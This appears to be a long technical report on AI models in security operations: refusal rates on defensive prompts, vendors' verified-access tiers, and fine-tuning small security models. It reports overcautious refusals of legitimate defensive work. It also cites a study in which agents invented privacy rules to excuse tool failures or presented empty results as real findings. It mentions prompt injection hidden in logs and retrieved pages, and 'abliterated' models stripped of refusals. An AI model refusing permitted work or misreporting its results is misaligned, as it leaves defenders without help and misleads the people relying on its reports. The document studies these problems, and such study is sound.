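*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which American student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The models are too old for these rates to describe current services.

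Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" drew refusals 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But these figures imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained such words, so most refusals happened without them, and avoiding them would not solve the problem.

A model can also answer and still be unhelpful. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) points out that a degraded answer, such as one that gives the wrong location for the flaw or suggests a poor fix, is harder to notice than a refusal.

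### Refusal as a reliability fault

A consistent refusal is fairly easy to manage because the team discovers it in the first test and gives the task to a person or another model. Intermittent refusals are worse because tests can miss them. If the service blocks a workflow in 10% of runs, a team would need 29 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. GPT-5.4 was far less consistent than that in tests by Dahiya and colleagues, refusing in two or three of five runs.

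The timing of a refusal also matters because an agent may already have acted by then. Astra refused almost immediately in 863 of 865 cases, but Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before the service stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or another older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. An agent that stops halfway through changing firewall rules could leave a network less secure than before.

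Developers also change their classifiers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic admitted a new classifier for Fable 5 in July 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A workflow that passed every test in June could start failing in July even if the team changed nothing.

Bianco calls the harm from these refusals the "safety penalty". After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand, possibly during an attack, while the attacker can choose a model that does not refuse. He thinks this trade-off was fair when frontier models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have closed most of the gap. He advises organisations to monitor refusal rates and aim for "operational sovereignty", where they have the final say over what their AI may do.

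Cisco has interests on both sides of this argument. It makes small security models that organisations can run themselves, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists it as a partner testing OpenAI's restricted-access models in Cisco's products.

How much the penalty matters depends on how good open-weight models are. If they nearly match frontier models, guardrails do little to hold attackers back, but defenders can switch to the same models, so the penalty is mostly the work of staying ready to switch. If they are well behind, refusals hurt defenders more but also deny attackers valuable help. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, three open-weight models completed 59–64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Attackers clearly have capable models that rarely refuse, but these tests don't settle whether those models can match Astra on well-protected systems.

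### When the refusal is really a broken tool

An agent may wrongly blame a policy for a tool failure. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave agents 12 simulated business tools, including ones for staff records, contracts and audit logs. Every tool reported success but returned unusable data: an empty list, a null value, a malformed message or a record with most fields missing. Singh ran 30 routine requests with each kind of failure on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3) at temperature zero. Of the 480 runs, 396 produced a valid answer.

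| Agent's response | Neutral instructions | With added privacy and security wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a policy or other restriction | 0.25% (1 of 396) | 3.95% (15 of 380) |
| Treated the bad data as a real result | 56.6% | – |
| Admitted a technical failure | 43.2% | – |

The added wording instructed agents to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. One agent then attributed its failure to retrieve a patient's allergies to "privacy and security protocols", although no rule prevented it. Nine of the 15 invented refusals involved medical records, and none involved the audit log, the tool closest to SOC work.

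The fifteenfold increase rests on a single case under neutral instructions, and the models are old. The 56.6% figure probably overstates the error rate, because a working database also returns an empty list when nothing matches. But the mistake would be serious in a SOC. An agent that reports "no suspicious logins" after a failed log query could end an investigation, and one that blames a security policy could lead the team to request wider access instead of repairing the connection.

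Logging each tool's raw output next to the agent's answer makes both mistakes easier to find. Singh also proposes an automatic check for policy language after an empty or malformed result. The check raised no false alarms in the neutral runs, but missed the one invented refusal because the agent used different words.

### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their guardrails for defenders they have checked. OpenAI was already expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The programme now has the name Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Their terms in late 2026 were:

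| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Review by OpenAI; for individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks on test systems, exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
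| Anthropic Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, multi-factor login; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic Red Team | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work, background checks; decision in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; no target date |

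Verified access is the most direct remedy, but it often excludes the newest models. OpenAI said in September that Blue users would get access to Astra's advanced functions after the first testers. In late November, it still listed Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models as having standard safeguards under Blue. A defender with Blue approval must therefore choose between a newer model and one that refuses less.

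Approval also adds ways for a workflow to fail. OpenAI leaves the wider access off by default, and from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, a program that omits one setting gets standard refusals. Anthropic says that if an organisation using its developer console exceeds the user limit, every workspace loses the wider access until the number of users falls back within the limit. In April 2026, SC Media reported complaints that Anthropic's API failed to recognise exemptions the company had approved. Both companies acknowledge that approved users may still get refusals.

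Customers also give up some privacy and control. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, which in a SOC may include details of an ongoing breach. It can also withdraw access at any time, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company that runs a SOC for others needs additional approval from Anthropic, while OpenAI directs such companies to a separate partner programme.

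### A clearer request, or a local model

Explaining the purpose of a request is easy, but the evidence suggests that it rarely works. Saebo and colleagues tried four introductions on a smaller set of 50 tasks. In one, the user said they were on the software's security team, and in another, that a client had authorised the test in writing. Three of the five models barely changed. Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, but only on risky requests. A developer has good reason not to trust these introductions, because attackers can write them too.

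Campbell and colleagues found that prompts claiming authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. The rate fell to 13.7% after they removed the claim from refused prompts. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a refused prompt can be accepted on a second try with the same wording.

Narrowing the task is more promising. Astra answered 99% of the analysis requests, so a team could ask it to explain a suspected flaw. A person or another model would then have to produce the proof of concept that confirms whether the flaw is real, which adds a handover.

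Running a model locally removes its developer's service from the workflow. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests. All ten of MiMo V2.6 Pro's refusals came from the company hosting it, so renting an open-weight model gives a team less independence than running it locally. A team that switches to a local model gives up access to the most capable closed models, takes on the hardware and maintenance, and loses a layer of protection. If an attacker hijacks the agent through prompt injection, a model that refuses almost nothing is unlikely to refuse the attacker's instructions, so permission limits in ordinary code become more important.

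Some teams use "abliterated" models, edited to remove refusals. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* warns that the editing may change other behaviour too, so a team should repeat its accuracy tests on the edited version. Any local fallback also has to be ready before an incident. Hugging Face could switch models during an incident because, as Bianco notes, hosting open-weight models is its business.

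## Fine-tuning small models on curated security data

A team that runs its own model avoids most refusals, but a general-purpose model small enough for one graphics card usually knows less about security than a frontier model. Fine-tuning is meant to narrow that gap. IBM and Cisco have both fine-tuned small models for security and published their methods and their own test results. Their models come close to much larger ones at matching a software flaw to the type of mistake behind it. Gains on other tasks are less consistent, and some abilities get worse.

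### Continued pre-training

A language model first learns by predicting the next token across a huge collection of general text. Continued pre-training repeats the exercise with text from one field. It adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A correct token with a probability of 20% adds about 1.6 to the sum, and one with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1. Nobody has to write questions or answers for this stage, so most of the work is finding enough good text.

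*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2025) describes how Cisco curated the training data for Foundation-Sec-8B, which starts from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. A web crawler gathered more than 4 tebibytes of raw data. Searching it for about 800 security terms found most of the relevant pages but also many irrelevant ones, so the team trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that a Google model had labelled. They then removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information, and repeated good documents about attackers' methods to give them more weight. This left just under 25 gibibytes of text (5.1 billion tokens), about 0.6% of the raw data.

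Ordinary quality filters worked badly on this material because security text is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A language filter used for one well-known web dataset would have rejected entries from CVE, the public catalogue of individual software vulnerabilities, for not looking enough like English. Some of Cisco's own filters also rejected pages from CVE and from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the team dropped most of its rule-based filters.

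### Supervised fine-tuning

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer, using pairs of an instruction x and a reference answer y with m tokens:

L = −(1/m) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same loss as before, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. (Some developers also count the instruction's tokens, at least in part. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, report that this often works better.)

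The loss measures how closely the model's output matches the reference answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If 2% of the training answers attribute a flaw to the wrong kind of mistake, training also pushes the model towards those errors.

IBM and Cisco disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning should teach new facts. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that new knowledge at this stage makes a model more likely to invent things. Cisco therefore taught the security knowledge in continued pre-training and used supervised fine-tuning mainly to teach the model to follow instructions. IBM skipped continued pre-training and put the security knowledge into the question-and-answer pairs used for fine-tuning. Neither company reports teaching the same facts to the same starting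 model in both ways, which would settle the disagreement.

### Low-rank adaptation

Training every parameter takes a lot of hardware. With common settings, it needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting intermediate results. IBM used 40 Nvidia A100 processors for about 31 hours to train its 4-billion-parameter model and about 67 hours to train the next size up.

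A team that only wants a model to follow its own ticket format can use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large matrix W in the model and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the team chooses. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16:

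- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters.
- B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, about 0.8% as many.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. Rank-16 corrections to all of them have about 42 million parameters, 0.5% of the model's total. The frozen model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the trained part adds less than one gigabyte, so the job can fit on a single GPU.

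B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the team can add BA to W permanently, which makes the model no slower than before, or store BA separately and use one base model with a different correction for each task. However, BA can change W in at most r independent directions, which is often enough for a format or a narrow task but leaves less room for a large body of new knowledge.

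### How IBM built its training data

IBM's CyberPal 2.0 is a family of four models with 4, 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters. The three smaller models are based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the largest on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both open-weight. Levi and colleagues at IBM presented the models at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They attribute the models' performance mainly to the training data, SecKnowledge 2.0.

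It started from an older IBM dataset of about 403,000 examples. IBM wrote programs to turn public security sources into about 153,000 instructions and answers. For example, a detection rule became an explanation of how to detect an attack, and a chain of links between a vulnerability, a weakness and an attack technique became a step-by-step argument. Language models generated the rest. Many of the answers were short and followed a template, with little explanation of the reasoning.

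To improve them, the researchers first divided the dataset into 105 types of task, such as listing the defences against a given attack pattern. For each type, a language model drafted an answer format, a list of the steps a good answer should follow. A security expert could test the draft on a few examples, edit it and try again. This took much less expert time than writing 105 formats from scratch.

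The next step was to find evidence. Some examples came with a source document, such as a report on an attack. For the others, a model proposed two search queries, and a second step discarded any that seemed unlikely to add useful information. The program kept up to two readable pages per query and passed them on in full, because automatic summaries often left out details that the format required.

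OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then rewrote each answer using the format and the evidence. A judge model compared the old and new answers in both orders, since such models can favour whichever answer comes first. It chose the new answer 85.6% of the time and the old one 5.6%. In most of the remaining cases, its choice changed with the order.

The judge also scored how well each new answer agreed with the facts in the old one, and the average was 9.25 out of 10. This is a fairly weak check because it treats the old answer as the truth. One published example concerns ARP poisoning, in which an attacker forges address information to redirect traffic on a local network. The old answer said the attack converts IP addresses to physical addresses, which is what the ordinary protocol does. The new answer corrects this mistake, so a strict judge would have marked it down. The check is also likely to miss an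 error that came from a retrieved page if the old answer didn't cover that point.

The results depended on the starting model as well as the data. Levi and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on SecKnowledge 2.0, one from the raw Qwen3 base model and one from the chat model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned. Across three tests, the version built on the base model averaged 76.0% and the version built on the chat model averaged 66.5%, compared with 60.9% for the chat model without IBM's training. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a team that fine-tunes a finished chat model, as many do, could see much smaller gains than IBM reports.

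### Large gains on one task

Levi and colleagues tested the models on nine security benchmarks. Two come from CTIBench, a public benchmark for threat intelligence. Its multiple-choice questions cover attackers, their techniques and security standards. In its root-cause mapping task, the model must identify the entry in CWE, the public catalogue of types of weakness, that matches a vulnerability's CVE description. For example, a description of a web page that displays a visitor's input without checking it should lead to CWE-79, cross-site scripting.

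The table compares each CyberPal model with the finished chat or reasoning model from the same family:

| Model size | Average of nine tests | CVE-to-CWE mapping | CyberMetric (general security knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.2% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 81.2% | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| 8 billion | 65.9% → 80.4% | 63.3% → 86.0% | 88.5% → 89.9% |
| 14 billion | 69.6% → 81.8% | 70.5% → 86.0% | 89.9% → 90.0% |
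| 20 billion | 70.9% → 80.3% | 69.0% → 87.4% | 90.2% → 89.1% |

Average gains were 7 to 14 percentage points, and gains on mapping were 16 to 31. After training, even the smallest model did slightly better at mapping than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 80.0%. CyberMetric scores barely changed, probably because the original models already got nearly nine in ten questions right. The 20-billion-parameter model lost about a point on matching weaknesses to their technical consequences and gained only 0.2 points on proposing detections and defences.

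IBM created five of the nine tests for its earlier dataset, and these five draw on some of the same public catalogues as the training data. The three larger models gained more on IBM's tests (10 to 17 points on average) than on the other four (8 to 12 points), but the smallest model gained less on IBM's tests (5 points) than on the others (10 points). Similarity between the training data and the tests may therefore explain some of the gains, but it doesn't explain all of them.

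Test questions in the training data would be a more serious problem. Levi and colleagues report no check for this on the nine benchmarks. Such leaks do occur. Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact matches for 83% of CTIBench's mapping questions in Primus-Reasoning, a public security training set. The dataset's creators had openly built it from CTIBench, but a team that trained on it without reading the documentation would get meaningless CTIBench scores. Automatic checks can also raise false alarms, because security texts share so much vocabulary. A search for similar meanings flagged 28% of one CyberMetric test in a general training set, but a language model that reviewed the matches confirmed only 0.6%.

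### What each part of the data added

Levi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on several versions of the data:

| Training data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None from IBM (Qwen3 4B as released) | 65.2% |
| Original dataset | 68.6% |
| Rewritten with general-purpose formats and search | 70.0% |
| Rewritten with expert formats, without search | 71.1% |
| Rewritten with expert formats and search | 72.7% |

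Nearly half of the total gain came from the original dataset. Using expert formats instead of general-purpose ones added 2.6 points, and search added 1.6. Search helped the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models more, adding about 3 points to each. The first row isn't a clean baseline because it is Alibaba's finished chat model, while the models in the other rows were trained from the base model.

Averages can hide large changes in individual tasks. When Levi and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the model that rewrites the answers, the average fell only from 72.7% to 72.3%. But the score on CVE-to-CWE mapping dropped from 81.2% to 70.8%, which would matter to a team that needs a model for vulnerability work, while the score on a test with deliberately misleading wrong options rose from 68.0% to 78.5%. They report a single training run for each version, so it is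 hard to know how much of these changes came from the rewriting and how much from chance.

### Cisco's three models

Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B in three versions. The base model has had only continued pre-training. For the Instruct version, Cisco added supervised fine-tuning and then trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. The newest version writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on about two million generated examples, then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify.

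Cisco ran each security test five or ten times and reports the mean and standard deviation, whereas IBM ran its models at temperature zero and gives one score. The table shows Cisco's means, with the score of the corresponding version of Llama 3.1 8B in brackets. The testing method changed between reports, so scores can be compared fairly only within a cell.

| Foundation-Sec-8B version | CVE-to-CWE mapping | SecBench (broad security knowledge) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
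|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.0% (63.0%) | 72.3% (73.5%) | 59.3% (61.7%) |
| Instruct | 69.2% (55.8%) | 68.5% (72.3%) | 60.2% (67.9%) |
| Reasoning | 75.3% (53.1%) | 72.5% (74.9%) | 68.3% (69.8%) |

All three versions improved at mapping, by between 9 and 22 points, but did slightly worse than ordinary Llama on SecBench, another security test. Training on billions of tokens of security text therefore made the model much better at one kind of analysis but didn't improve its general security knowledge, at least as SecBench measures it.

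When the Reasoning version answered the same mapping questions repeatedly, its score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Repeated runs don't measure how much the score would change with different questions. For a score near 75% on 1,000 questions, that variation adds a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a lead of one or two points over another model is weak evidence of a real difference, even when both scores are averaged over repeated runs.

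### Do these models match frontier models?

Levi and colleagues say that CyberPal matches or surpasses frontier models on core threat-intelligence tasks. They base this claim on the two CTIBench tests, where they compared CyberPal mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's experimental security model Sec-Gemini v1. All four came out between 2024 and April 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how CyberPal performs against the frontier models of late 2026.

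The results are mixed even against those older models. The largest CyberPal model scored 87.4% on mapping and Sec-Gemini 86.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the multiple-choice test, CyberPal came second with 75.7%, behind Sec-Gemini's 86.3%. However, Sec-Gemini can use Google's threat-intelligence data, while CyberPal had no external data to draw on.

Yang and colleagues at Cisco included OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025:

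| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, CVE-to-CWE mapping | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| The same task with recent vulnerabilities | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| Threat-intelligence questions that need several steps | 41.1% | 64.3% |
| SecBench | 72.5% | 88.8% |

The small model roughly matches GPT-5 on mapping but is far behind on everything else in the table. Mapping suits a small model because the description supplies most of the evidence and the answer comes from a fixed catalogue. The multi-step questions require the model to connect several facts, some of which it must already know.

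CyberPal's 86% and Foundation-Sec's 75% on mapping don't show that IBM's model is better, because IBM and Cisco ran the test differently. IBM's version had at least 1,995 questions and Cisco's had 1,000. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 69.0% in IBM's test and 61.0% in Cisco's. CyberPal 8B beat Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on all nine benchmarks in IBM's tests, but it started from a newer base model, and IBM did not include the Reasoning version of Foundation-Sec.

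Formatting can matter even more than the choice of questions. DeepHat, another small security model, scored 66.4% on mapping in Cisco's 2025 report and 43.4% in its 2026 report. Yang and colleagues explain that DeepHat often failed to put its answer on the last line, where the scoring program looked for it. An answer in the wrong place is as useless as a wrong answer to a program that acts on the output, but the low score is a poor measure of DeepHat's security knowledge.

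### From exam questions to SOC work

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions or short labels, and their topics don't match a SOC's daily work. Levi and colleagues sorted their benchmark questions by subject, some under more than one, and counted 5,723 for application security and 1,531 for security operations. An analyst also has to find the relevant evidence in long logs and notice what is missing, without a set of answers to choose from.

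CyberSOCEval comes closer to this work, although it is still multiple choice. One part tests models on reports from a sandbox, an isolated system that runs suspected malware and records what it does, and the other tests them on published threat reports. Because questions can have several correct options, the strict score gives credit only if an answer contains all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score gives partial credit by dividing the number of options in both the answer and the key by the number in either. If the key is A and C and the model answers A, C and D, the strict score is 0 and the Jaccard score is 2/3.

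IBM published these results for the threat-report questions:

| Model | Strict score | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B → CyberPal 4B | 6.0% → 19.4% | 10.1% → 51.9% |
| Qwen3 8B → CyberPal 8B | 42.9% → 38.6% | 58.6% → 65.6% |
| Qwen3 14B → CyberPal 14B | 43.5% → 45.1% | 63.1% → 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.3% | 72.6% |

After IBM's training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave more partly correct answers but fewer fully correct ones. The 14-billion-parameter model improved a little on both scores but remained behind GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Qwen3 4B scored so low that it probably often failed to answer in the required format. If so, some of CyberPal 4B's improvement is better formatting.

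IBM did not run the malware part, whose questions can be up to 128,000 tokens long, or about 32,000 in a shortened version. CyberPal was trained on texts of at most 8,192 tokens. This limit could matter more in a SOC than a few points on a benchmark, since a single investigation can easily produce more log data than that. The program around the model would have to select which evidence to give it.

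Levi and colleagues also built two tests from applied security work. In the first, the model reads a threat report that was not in its training data and chooses the matching ATT&CK technique from a list. All four CyberPal models improved on their baselines, by 2.75 to 8.75 points. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.75%, higher than both the 8- and 20-billion-parameter models. All the scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test of about 400 questions, few enough that the smaller gains could be chance.

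In the second, the model adjusts a vulnerability's severity score for a particular product. CVE entries normally have a score from 0 to 10 that assumes fairly bad conditions, and the true risk may be lower if, for example, the product runs the vulnerable program with few privileges. Levi and colleagues used CVEs from 2025 and compared the models' scores with those of security experts. All four CyberPal models were off by about 1.7 points on average, while their baselines were off by 1.75 to 2.6.

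An error of 1.7 points is often enough to move a vulnerability from "medium" to "high", so a person would still need to check scores that decide what gets patched first. Part of the improvement may again come from better formatting, because an answer without a readable score counted as an error of 10 points. Qwen3 14B had an average error of 2.6, compared with 1.75 for the smaller Qwen3 8B. If one in ten of the larger model's answers had been unreadable, that alone would explain the difference.

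### Knowledge that ages

A fine-tuned model has no information about vulnerabilities published after its training data was collected, which matters more for some tasks than others. Yang and colleagues at Cisco repeated the CVE-to-CWE mapping test with 3,000 entries from 2024 and 2025 that were not in the model's training data. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning's score fell from 75.3% to 70.4%. GPT-5 fell by 2.7 points, o3-mini by 7.6, and every other model in the comparison also did worse, so the newer entries may be harder. Mapping performance seems to hold up fairly well over time because the new description is in the prompt, and the model only needs to have learned the catalogue of weaknesses, which changes slowly.

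A question such as "Is our version of this product affected by the flaw announced yesterday?" requires information newer than the model's training data. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program looks up the current record and adds it to the model's input, as Sec-Gemini does with Google's threat intelligence. The search in IBM's pipeline ran while IBM was writing the training data, so it gives the model only what the pages said then. Frequent supervised fine-tuning on new CVEs is another option, but Cisco avoids it for fear of teaching the model to invent facts. Retrieval has its own risk, since an attacker may be able to plant a prompt injection in a retrieved page.

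### Lost general ability

Training a model on one field can weaken it in others, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Cisco's results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, show a milder form. Continued pre-training lowered the base model's score by 2.4 points. The Instruct version scored 7.7 points below Llama's own Instruct version, and Weerawardhena and colleagues accept that this may indicate a narrow base of knowledge.

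As a remedy, Cisco tried mixing in general material. Only a little over a quarter of the supervised examples for the Reasoning version concern security, while about a third are mathematics and programming. That version's deficit on MMLU was 1.5 points. Cisco changed the data mixture and the use of written reasoning at the same time, so some of the recovery could come from the reasoning.

After supervised training alone, the Reasoning model scored 9.6% on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, against 54.1% for Llama. Yang and colleagues think the model had the necessary knowledge but followed instructions poorly. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 54.8%, although none of the examples used in that stage came from HotpotQA. A team that stops after supervised fine-tuning and checks only security benchmarks could miss this kind of damage. IBM's nine benchmarks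 all concern security, so they don't measure how much general ability CyberPal lost.

Compressing the model to save memory can also undo some of the gain. Storing the parameters of CyberPal 8B in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced its peak memory use from about 19 gigabytes to 6.5, but lowered its score by about 4 points on the nine tests and by more than 9 on the one with misleading options. Eight-bit storage lowered the score by less than a point, but it was slow. Levi and colleagues measured 22 seconds for a 128-token answer from the smallest model, compared with 4 seconds at full precision.

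### Weaker safety behaviour

The finished versions of open models have usually had training to refuse harmful requests. A developer who starts from the raw base model, as IBM and Cisco did, begins without most of that training and has to replace it. Cisco measured the result with HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as malware, fraud and violence:

| Model and protection | Harmful requests refused or handled safely |
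|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, no added instructions | 54.25% |
| With written safety instructions | 93.0% |
| With the instructions and Llama Guard 3 | 98.25% |

Two simple remedies, a paragraph of instructions and a guard model, removed nearly all the unsafe answers. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Yang and colleagues don't report how many legitimate security questions the protected model refuses. A company that chose a local model to avoid refusals should measure this before adding the same protection. An operator can also change the instructions, and a prompt injection may override them.

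For a SOC, injected text is probably a greater danger than an analyst who asks for something harmful. Weerawardhena and colleagues warn that Cisco did not train the Instruct version to resist prompt injection, and HarmBench does not test for it. Neither IBM nor Cisco reports how often text hidden in a log or an email takes control of its model.

IBM found a different side effect in CyberPal, which writes less secure code than the models it was compared with. Levi and colleagues gave the models programming tasks based on real insecure code and scanned their answers with an automatic checker that looks for 50 types of weakness. The share of answers that passed was 6.5 points lower for CyberPal on average. The largest drop, from 80% to 67%, was in the 4-billion-parameter model when it received written instructions. The training had made the models much better at naming weaknesses, but not at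 avoiding them in their own code. Levi and colleagues note that the comparison models had extra training in safe behaviour. They consider the loss modest and report no attempt to fix it, so a team that lets such a model write scripts should run a similar checker on the code before using it.

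## Training small models for a single security task

CyberPal and Foundation-Sec came closest to frontier models on the narrow task of matching a flaw to its type of weakness. Cisco's Antares models are even smaller, with 350 million to 3 billion parameters, and Cisco trained them only to find the files in a software project that contain a given type of weakness. In Cisco's test, the largest one nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at less than a hundredth of the cost, though both models missed most of the vulnerable files.

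### Why a narrow task suits a small model

A general-purpose model has to store knowledge about many subjects in its parameters. Searching a project for a weakness takes much less knowledge, because the evidence is in the code. The model needs to recognise types of weakness, use a few search commands and keep track of what it has already found. Its answer is a list of file names, which a program can check against the known answer. Developers can therefore train it on many attempts without paying people to grade them.

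*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) starts from IBM's open-weight Granite 4.0 models, which scored close to zero on the task before training. After training, the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters both scored higher than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion.

The models seem to have learned mostly how to search code. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the task was to find the files that need changing to fix an ordinary bug, Antares-3B scored 66.5%, compared with 68.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained for that job. The training did little for broader abilities. On a general test of calling software tools, Antares-3B's overall score rose only from 27.9 to 28.6, although its score on tasks with many steps rose from 20.4 to 36.4.

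### How Antares searches a project

The model receives the number and general description of a weakness from the CWE catalogue, plus read-only access to a copy of the project. It gets no report of the specific flaw and no hint about where to look. It can run up to 15 commands that list, search or read files, and by default it sees at most 2,000 characters of each command's output. It must then submit a ranked list of suspect files or declare that it found no matching weakness. Since it cannot change files or reach the network, a bad answer wastes time but does no direct damage.

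In one published search, Antares-3B looked for a vulnerability in fickling, a Python library that checks saved data files for malicious code. The library's list of dangerous operations was incomplete, which made it vulnerable. The model listed the main folder, searched for words such as "pickle", "load" and "unsafe", and then listed the source files. It opened `pickle.py`, which contained only a notice that the code had moved to `fickle.py`. Next it read `analysis.py`, where it found a fixed list of forbidden function names, and finally opened `fickle.py`. After 14 commands it submitted `fickle.py` and `analysis.py`, the two vulnerable files.

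GPT-5.5 used all 15 of its commands, many of them on the code that calls these files, and submitted one correct file and one wrong one. Vijay and colleagues chose this example, so it shows how a search works but is weak evidence of which model is better.

### Learning from scored attempts

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on security reasoning, general research tasks and recorded code searches. Cisco then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training compares the scores and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

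The main part of the score measures how well the submitted files match the known vulnerable ones. Vijay and colleagues measure this in their tests with File F1, the standard F1 score computed over files.

Suppose the model makes G attempts at a task and attempt i earns the reward rᵢ. In the standard form of GRPO, the program turns each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the average reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. The table shows four attempts at an invented task with two vulnerable files, using File F1 as the whole reward:

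| Attempt | Files submitted | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both vulnerable files | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 2 | One vulnerable, one harmless | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | One vulnerable, one harmless | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Two harmless files | 0 | −1.41 |

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √((0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4), or about 0.354. Training therefore makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the fourth less likely. For each token that the model wrote, it tries to increase

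min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in the first attempt had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in the same update brings no further benefit. This stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Cisco also penalised the model for drifting far from its fine-tuned version.

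If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is one reason to fine-tune the model before using GRPO, since a model that always fails gets no training signal. GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole attempt, so a useless command in a successful search becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

Cisco also rewards the model for valid use of the tools, gathering evidence before answering and submitting an answer at all, and penalises it for naming files that don't exist. Vijay and colleagues don't report how much each part counts.

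Most of the final score came from supervised fine-tuning, which brought Antares-3B to a File F1 of 0.198. GRPO raised this to 0.223. GRPO's effect on the kind of errors depended on model size. The smallest model went from submitting 1.3 files per task to 4.2, which raised its recall from 0.101 to 0.178 but lowered its precision from 0.149 to 0.136. The largest model went from 2.7 files to 1.8. Its precision rose from 0.240 to 0.303, and its recall barely changed.

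### Results on VLoc Bench

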